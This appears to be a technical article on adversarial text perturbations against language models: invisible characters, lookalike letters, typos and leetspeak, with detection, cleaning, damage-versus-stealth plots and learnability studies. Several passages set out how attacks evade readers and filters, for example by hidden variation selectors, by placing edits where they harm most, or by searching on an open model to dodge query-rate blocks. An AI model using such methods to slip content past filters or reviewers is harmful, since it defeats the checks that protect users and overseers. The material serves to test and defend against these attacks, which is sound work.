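Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of clean text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which concerns AI agents that make purchases, describes a false-alarm test with 50 synthetic samples, including product descriptions, multilingual prose, developer documentation and reviews full of emoji. The range is sensible, but even zero false alarms in 50 samples would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean samples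 with no false alarms.

### Legitimate text that looks altered

Some text needs invisible characters to display correctly. Many emoji are made of several emoji joined by zero-width joiners, and deleting the joiners can turn a family emoji into a row of separate people. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns that removing all zero-width characters would break these emoji and some text in Indic scripts. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns instead.

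In Persian, an invisible character can change a word's meaning. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner but "names" without it. The Malayalam word for an eyewitness is also incorrect without the non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display properly.

A filter can allow these characters only where the script needs them. For instance, the Unicode rules permit a non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, so one between two Latin letters in "apples" would break the rules. The rules were written for identifiers such as web addresses, so a filter for ordinary messages would also need an exception for emoji.

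Names can also cause false alarms. "Dvořák" fails an ASCII-only check and may not be in a spellchecker's dictionary. A Russian name written in Cyrillic in an English message may consist entirely of letters with Latin lookalikes. The Unicode Consortium warns that a general search for lookalikes will flag many legitimate strings in Latin or Cyrillic, because the two alphabets have so many similar letters.

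Chemical formulas, model numbers and code can resemble leetspeak or random capitals. "H2O", "mp3" and "getUserId2" are all correct as written. A filter for programming or science questions should therefore treat code and formulas separately, or at least be tested for false alarms on many examples of them.

People also alter their spelling for fun, for emphasis or to avoid moderation. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues collected more than 600,000 such respellings from online text, including "dirrrty" and "demokRATs". They also used TextBugger, a program that imitates human misspellings, to generate 244 variants of five offensive words. At least 50 Reddit commenters had used 126 of these variants. A filter can't tell from the spelling alone whether a person or a program produced a variant like these. Defenders who want to block only machine-made changes should include real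 informal messages, odd spellings intact, in the clean set.

### Flagging and restoring

Restoring a text is harder than flagging it, because the program has to recover the original, and a mistake can change the question.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how well a cleaner restored altered English documents. Their cleaner deletes zero-width characters, replaces lookalikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applies NFKC. It exactly restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters. The other 3% differed because NFKC had also changed original characters. It exactly restored only 31% of the documents with lookalikes, because the table lacked one of the two lookalikes used for capital I, though the results were close to the originals. The cleaner has no step for repairing misspellings, synonyms or changed capitals.

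Unicode's full list removed more of the lookalikes than the short table did (98% against 62%), but it also rewrote more clean documents (15% against 3%). One reason is that the full list maps different characters with similar shapes to the same letter. For example, it turns the digit 1 into a lowercase l, so "12 apples" would become "l2 apples". This is harmless when a program compares two strings, but the Unicode Consortium says the results are not meant for display. They are also unsuitable as input for a model that has to do arithmetic.

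NFKC can damage maths too. It changes a superscript 9 to an ordinary 9, so 2⁹, which is 512, becomes 29. It also changes ¼ to a 1, a slash and a 4, so 1¼ cups in a recipe would read as 11/4 cups, more than twice as much. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and recommends NFC for general use.

Spelling changes are harder to undo than changes to character codes. Le and colleagues attacked two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and tried to undo the changes with programs that removed accents, replaced lookalikes and corrected spelling. Removing accents cut the success rate of an accent-based attack on RoBERTa from nearly 100% to between 5 and 17%. With all three programs, attacks based on misspellings still succeeded 66% of the time, and those that used people's own respellings 74%.

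Keeping the original text next to the cleaned copy is safer. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the two, raising an alert when cleaning has removed control or format characters, and recording what changed. A cleaner that silently deletes 75 invisible characters from the apple problem gives the model a clean question but hides possible tampering.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that cleaning incoming texts helped a detector of machine-written text, but cleaning its training data did not. Cleaning the training data removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from.

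A defender should test a cleaner on unaltered questions as well as altered ones, and compare the numbers in each question before and after cleaning. If a digit, exponent or fraction has changed, the system should keep the original question and send it for review.

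## Weighing damage against the chance of being noticed

People often claim that a stronger perturbation is easier to notice. To check this, a tester has to measure the damage and the chance of detection on the same altered texts, then plot one against the other.

### How to draw the plot

For each perturbation at each rate, the tester needs the model's accuracy loss, the share of altered texts that readers judge to be altered, and the share that the filter flags. The tester can then plot accuracy loss against detection by readers on one graph and against detection by the filter on another. A line through all the rates of one perturbation shows how accuracy loss and detection change as the rate rises.

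Each graph also needs a vertical line at the false-alarm rate. If readers suspect 21% of unaltered texts, as they did in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a perturbation that they suspect equally often is invisible in practice. Every model and every filter needs its own graph, because one filter may catch a change that another misses.

Perturbation $A$ dominates perturbation $B$ if it does at least as much damage, is no more noticeable, and is strictly better for the attacker in one of these respects. With $L$ for accuracy loss and $D$ for the chance of detection, this means

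$$L_A \ge L_B \quad\text{and}\quad D_A \le D_B,$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. On the graph, $A$ lies above $B$, to its left, or both. An attacker has no reason to use $B$. A defender with little time can test $A$ first, but should still test ordinary typos, because users make them without comparing the alternatives.

Whether one perturbation beats another on both damage and concealment depends on the observer. In results from Zhuo and colleagues, adding three invisible characters after each visible one lowered Qwen3-30B's maths accuracy far more than shuffling the letters of each word did. Readers don't see the invisible characters, so these beat shuffling on both measures. A filter that checks character codes flags every text with invisible characters and none of the shuffled ones, so neither perturbation is better on both.

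Small differences can come from chance, so a tester should require a clear gap in at least one measure before ruling a perturbation out. The tester must also compare perturbations at the same rate of alteration. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared nine word-replacement attacks on several criteria, including grammar and clarity, and report that six lie on the Pareto front, which means that no other attack beats them on every criterion. On suspicion and preserved sentiment alone, only FGA and IGA remain on the front. But these two never change more than 20% of the words, while the others could change up to 40% in the study, so FGA and IGA may raise less suspicion simply because they alter fewer words.

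The choice of damage measure can also reverse a ranking. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied six kinds of change to 300 passages and measured the effect on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At a rate of 30%, random characters changed the model's continuation the most (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58 for random tokens). But random tokens caused the largest rise in a measure of surprise closely related to perplexity, from 3.9 to 8.6, against 7.2 for random characters. For a claim about reasoning, the vertical axis should show accuracy loss on reasoning questions rather than a substitute like these.

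### A worked example with a 40-word problem

Suppose that a maths problem has 40 words and that a reader spots each altered word with probability $d$, independently of the others. If $k$ words are altered, the chance of spotting at least one is

$$1-(1-d)^k.$$

In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants found 45.28% of the altered words in reviews they suspected, which gives $d = 0.4528$. At a rate of 5%, two of the 40 words change, so the chance of noticing at least one is $1-0.5472^2$, or about 70%.

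Consider a spelling filter that flags any text with three or more words missing from its dictionary. If the dictionary lacks 1% of ordinary words and every typo produces a non-word, the filter would wrongly flag a little under 1% of clean 40-word problems. Flagging texts for a single unknown word would raise that rate to 33% ($1-0.99^{40}$).

The accuracy losses come from Zhu and colleagues. They are percentage-point drops on GSM8K, averaged over the four open models, whose mean accuracy on unperturbed text was 68.6%.

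| Rate | Altered words | Reader spots at least one | Filter flags the text | Loss, keyboard slips | Loss, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 70% | 32% | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 4 | 91% | 100% | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| 20% | 8 | 99.2% | 100% | 30.4 | 45.3 |
| 30% | 12 | 99.9% | 100% | 49.5 | 57.4 |

With keyboard slips, mean accuracy falls to 61.9% at the lowest rate and 19.1% at the highest. On the reader graph, the line starts well to the right and then climbs almost vertically. Raising the rate from 20% to 30% adds 19 points of damage but less than one point to the chance of detection. Most of the chance of detection therefore comes from the first few altered words, and an attacker who has already changed eight words has little reason to stop.

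The filter's line is even steeper, because four misspellings always exceed its limit. It flags a text with two misspellings only if at least one of the other 38 words is also missing from the dictionary. An attacker who has to get past both the filter and a reader would succeed about 20% of the time at the 5% rate ($0.68 \times 0.30$), assuming the filter and the reader miss texts independently, and would never succeed at the higher rates.

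In the table, letter swaps in two words do about as much damage as keyboard slips in four (13.7 and 12.9 points). If readers find swaps and slips equally easy to spot, an attacker who wants a loss of about 13 points should choose swaps, because they alter fewer words. This ranking applies only to these models and this benchmark.

Filler words are an even worse choice for an attacker, because they do almost no damage and a reader is very likely to notice an "um" in a maths problem.

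### Why the reader figures are only illustrative

The value of $d$ comes from people who read film and business reviews in which a program had replaced whole words, often with synonyms. Readers may spot a typo such as "applws" much more easily than an odd synonym, or they may miss it while solving an arithmetic problem.

The 45.28% is also probably too high, because it covers only reviews that participants had already judged to be altered. With the estimate of about 27% for all altered words, the chance of spotting at least one altered word is 47% at the 5% rate and 98% at the 30% rate.

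The weakest assumption is that readers notice or miss each altered word independently. Some people read carefully and others skim, so a reader who misses one altered word is more likely to miss the next. In the extreme case, 45% of readers would spot every altered word and the rest would spot none. The chance of detection would then stay at 45% however many typos an attacker added. Real detection rates fall somewhere between this case and the table's figures.

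The formula also predicts more suspicion than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. It gives a 91% chance of suspicion for a 20-word review with four altered words, while participants suspected 60% of altered reviews overall. This may be partly because a reader can notice an odd word without thinking a computer produced it. The formula also leaves out false alarms, since it gives unaltered text a 0% chance of suspicion.

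One finding does support the formula. The share of altered words that participants found didn't depend on how many words were altered, so it is reasonable to use the same $d$ at every rate. A tester who has run a reader study should still plot the measured shares instead of using the formula.

### Effective attacks and practical attacks

Searching for a perturbation has another drawback, because each attempt sends a query to the model. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) counts these queries for three attacks on five film-review classifiers. The classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet) are small and old by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

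BERTAttack uses one language model to choose replacement words that fool another. ChecklistAttack replaces words only with alternatives from a prepared list. TypoAttack inserts, deletes or swaps letters, or replaces them with letters from neighbouring keys. The table averages the published results over the five classifiers.

| Attack | Reviews misclassified | Words changed | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
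| BERTAttack | 94% | 2.8 | 106 |
| TypoAttack | 64% | 1.7 | 359 |
| ChecklistAttack | 22% | 1.1 | 2 |

In the table, the attacks that cause more reviews to be misclassified also change more words, so no attack is better than another on both measures. If the number of changed words is a fair measure of visibility, this supports the claim that stronger attacks are easier to notice. The individual misclassification rates are all multiples of 10%, so small differences between classifiers mean little.

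Vitorino and colleagues call the typos the least noticeable changes, but they ran no reader study. In Tonni and colleagues' reader study, a typo attack by the same inventors made readers more suspicious than two synonym attacks did, though it could change many more words than here. The number of changed words is therefore a poor substitute for a reader study.

Queries can expose an attacker even if the final text looks perfect. Vitorino and colleagues suggest a filter that detects many similar queries in a row and temporarily blocks them. It would probably catch someone who sends 359 versions of one review, but would almost certainly miss someone who sends two. An attacker can avoid the filter by searching for a perturbation on an open model and sending only the finished text to the target, as Gan and colleagues did with typos. For perturbations found by search, a tester should report the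 number of queries next to the two graphs.

### Learnability: how easily a model can be trained to notice

Neither graph covers the model as an observer. The best attempt to measure this is by Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*. They wanted to know why some perturbations harm a model more than others, and suspected that the harmful ones are those a model can easily learn to recognise. They call this property learnability and measure it as follows:

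1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1. The labels now have nothing to do with the content.
2. Perturb a share $p$ of the training texts labelled 1, and leave all the others alone.
3. Train the model to predict the labels. The only useful clue is the perturbation.
4. Take the test texts labelled 1 and measure the model's accuracy on them with and without the perturbation.

The difference between the two accuracies is the learnability at that value of $p$:

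$$\text{learnability}(p)=A_{\text{perturbed}}-A_{\text{unperturbed}}.$$

A model that has learned nothing scores the same on both versions, so the difference is 0. A model that has learned the rule perfectly answers 1 for every perturbed text and 0 for every clean one, so the difference is 1.

The labels had to be random. If the researchers had perturbed only the positive film reviews, the model could have used words such as "wonderful" to predict the label, and the researchers could not have known whether it had learned to recognise the perturbation.

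Zhang and colleagues used eight values of $p$, from 0.001 (one text in a thousand) to 1. At $p=1$, every model learned every perturbation, so differences appear only when examples are scarce. The team summarised each curve by the area under it, with $p$ on a logarithmic scale to give small values more weight. If the logarithms are to base 10, a perturbation that a model recognised perfectly even at the lowest $p$ would score 3.

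They trained BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and TextRNN, an older kind of network, on three datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, and YELP contains reviews of businesses. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, and the task is to decide whether they mean the same thing. The table shows the average learnability, with an extra column that excludes TextRNN.

| Perturbation | IMDB | IMDB without TextRNN | YELP | QQP |
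|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | 2.065 | 1.932 | 2.053 | 1.738 |
| Similar-looking letters | 1.934 | 1.881 | 1.976 | 1.648 |
| Abbreviations | 1.788 | 1.644 | 1.655 | 1.107 |
| Random capitals | 1.716 | 1.608 | 1.677 | 1.150 |
| Keyboard typos | 1.578 | 1.582 | 1.479 | 0.808 |
| Doubled punctuation | 1.495 | 1.311 | left out | 0.764 |
| Word shuffling | 1.424 | 1.701 | 1.345 | 1.306 |
| Added or missing spaces | 1.361 | 1.522 | 1.504 | 0.601 |

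Leetspeak was the easiest to learn on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its strong effect on tokens. This fits Zychlinski and Kainan's later finding that counting characters per token identifies heavy leetspeak almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues left doubled punctuation out for YELP because its reviews already contain plenty of it, as in "The burgers are awesome!!"

Readers easily notice shuffled words. For three of the four models, shuffling was the third easiest change to learn on every dataset, though on YELP it was practically level with random capitals. Those three had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text and had probably learned normal word order. The fourth model, TextRNN, scored only 0.594 on shuffled IMDB reviews and 0.401 on YELP. Across all four models, shuffling ranked as nearly the hardest change to learn on IMDB and the hardest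 on YELP, almost entirely because of TextRNN's low scores.

### Learnability and damage

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models on clean texts with the real labels and measured how far their accuracy fell on perturbed texts. They define robustness as accuracy on perturbed texts minus accuracy on clean ones, so a larger drop means lower robustness. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.643 on IMDB, −0.821 on YELP and −0.695 on QQP. The perturbations that a model could most easily learn to recognise therefore tended to harm its accuracy most.

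Training on perturbed examples also helped most against the most learnable changes, with correlations of 0.756, 0.846 and 0.750. This helps defenders, because the training tends to work best against the changes that do the most damage to a model without it.

This is the best evidence that stronger perturbations are easier for a trained filter to detect, such as a model trained to separate perturbed from clean texts. Learnability measures how few perturbed examples the model needs to learn to do this.

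But the experiment didn't control how much of each text changed. In the printed 12-word example, leetspeak alters nine words and the keyboard typo alters one. Changing more words should make a perturbation both easier to learn and more harmful, whatever its type, so the correlation may largely reflect the amount of change. Comparing all eight perturbations at the same rate would show how much of the correlation remains.

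There are other limits:

- Each correlation rests on only 28 or 32 combinations of model and perturbation. These share the same four models, so they aren't independent and the reported significance is probably too strong.
- Zhang and colleagues tested no reasoning tasks, no readers and no invisible characters. A tokenizer that deletes an invisible character would make it both harmless and impossible to learn, while one that keeps it could make it very easy to learn.
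- The experiment shows that a model can learn to recognise a change, not that a chatbot notices it in ordinary use.
- Zhang and colleagues say themselves that they haven't shown that learnability causes the loss of robustness.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current language models. Chan and colleagues compared similar perturbations on slightly newer models, up to Qwen2.5-1.5B, but they measured disruption and didn't train the models to recognise the changes.

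A repeat could use one training run instead of the eight needed for the full curve. On IMDB, learnability at the single value $p=0.02$ predicted robustness almost as well as the full curve (−0.636 against −0.643). The value has to be chosen carefully, because at $p=0.05$ the correlation almost disappeared (−0.158). A tester could fine-tune a small open model in this way, or put a few dozen randomly labelled texts in a chatbot's prompt and ask it to label new ones. The prompt version would be closer to ordinary use, but a chatbot that learned leetspeak in training might recognise it without learning anything from the examples.

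### Where strength costs stealth

The claim holds best when one kind of visible change becomes more frequent. As the worked example shows, more typos lower accuracy further and give a reader more chances to spot one. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that suspicion rose with the number of altered words. Even here, further changes soon add almost nothing to the chance of being noticed, because nearly every reader has already noticed.

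Adding more invisible variation selectors after each character lowers accuracy sharply but doesn't make a person more likely to notice, because the text looks the same on screen. The line on the reader graph is therefore vertical at the false-alarm rate, the rate at which readers flag unaltered text. A filter that checks for these characters catches all three versions, so the added damage doesn't increase detection there either, because even the weakest version is already caught.

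A character filter can't detect word shuffling, however many words move, but a reader would spot heavy shuffling immediately. Some of the apparent damage from heavy shuffling comes from questions that have become impossible for anyone to answer. In the tests on GPT-2, shuffling the tokens within one stretch of text changed the model's output less than any of the other five perturbations did at the same rate.

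The same number of edits can do different amounts of damage. Chan and colleagues compared random token replacements with harmful ones chosen for the same positions. Their attack picked positions at random, used gradients to list 50 damaging tokens for each, and kept the one that made the text least probable according to the model. The chosen tokens did more damage than the random ones to the output of all six models. Counting altered words would rate the two versions as equally visible, but nobody showed the texts to readers, so the chosen tokens could still look odder.

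The damage also depends on where an edit is placed. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, swapped letters did far more harm in the part of a maths problem needed for the answer than in an irrelevant sentence, yet a spelling filter would treat both alike. An attacker can therefore often do more damage by moving an edit instead of adding another, and a tester who places edits at random will underestimate how much harm a few typos can do.
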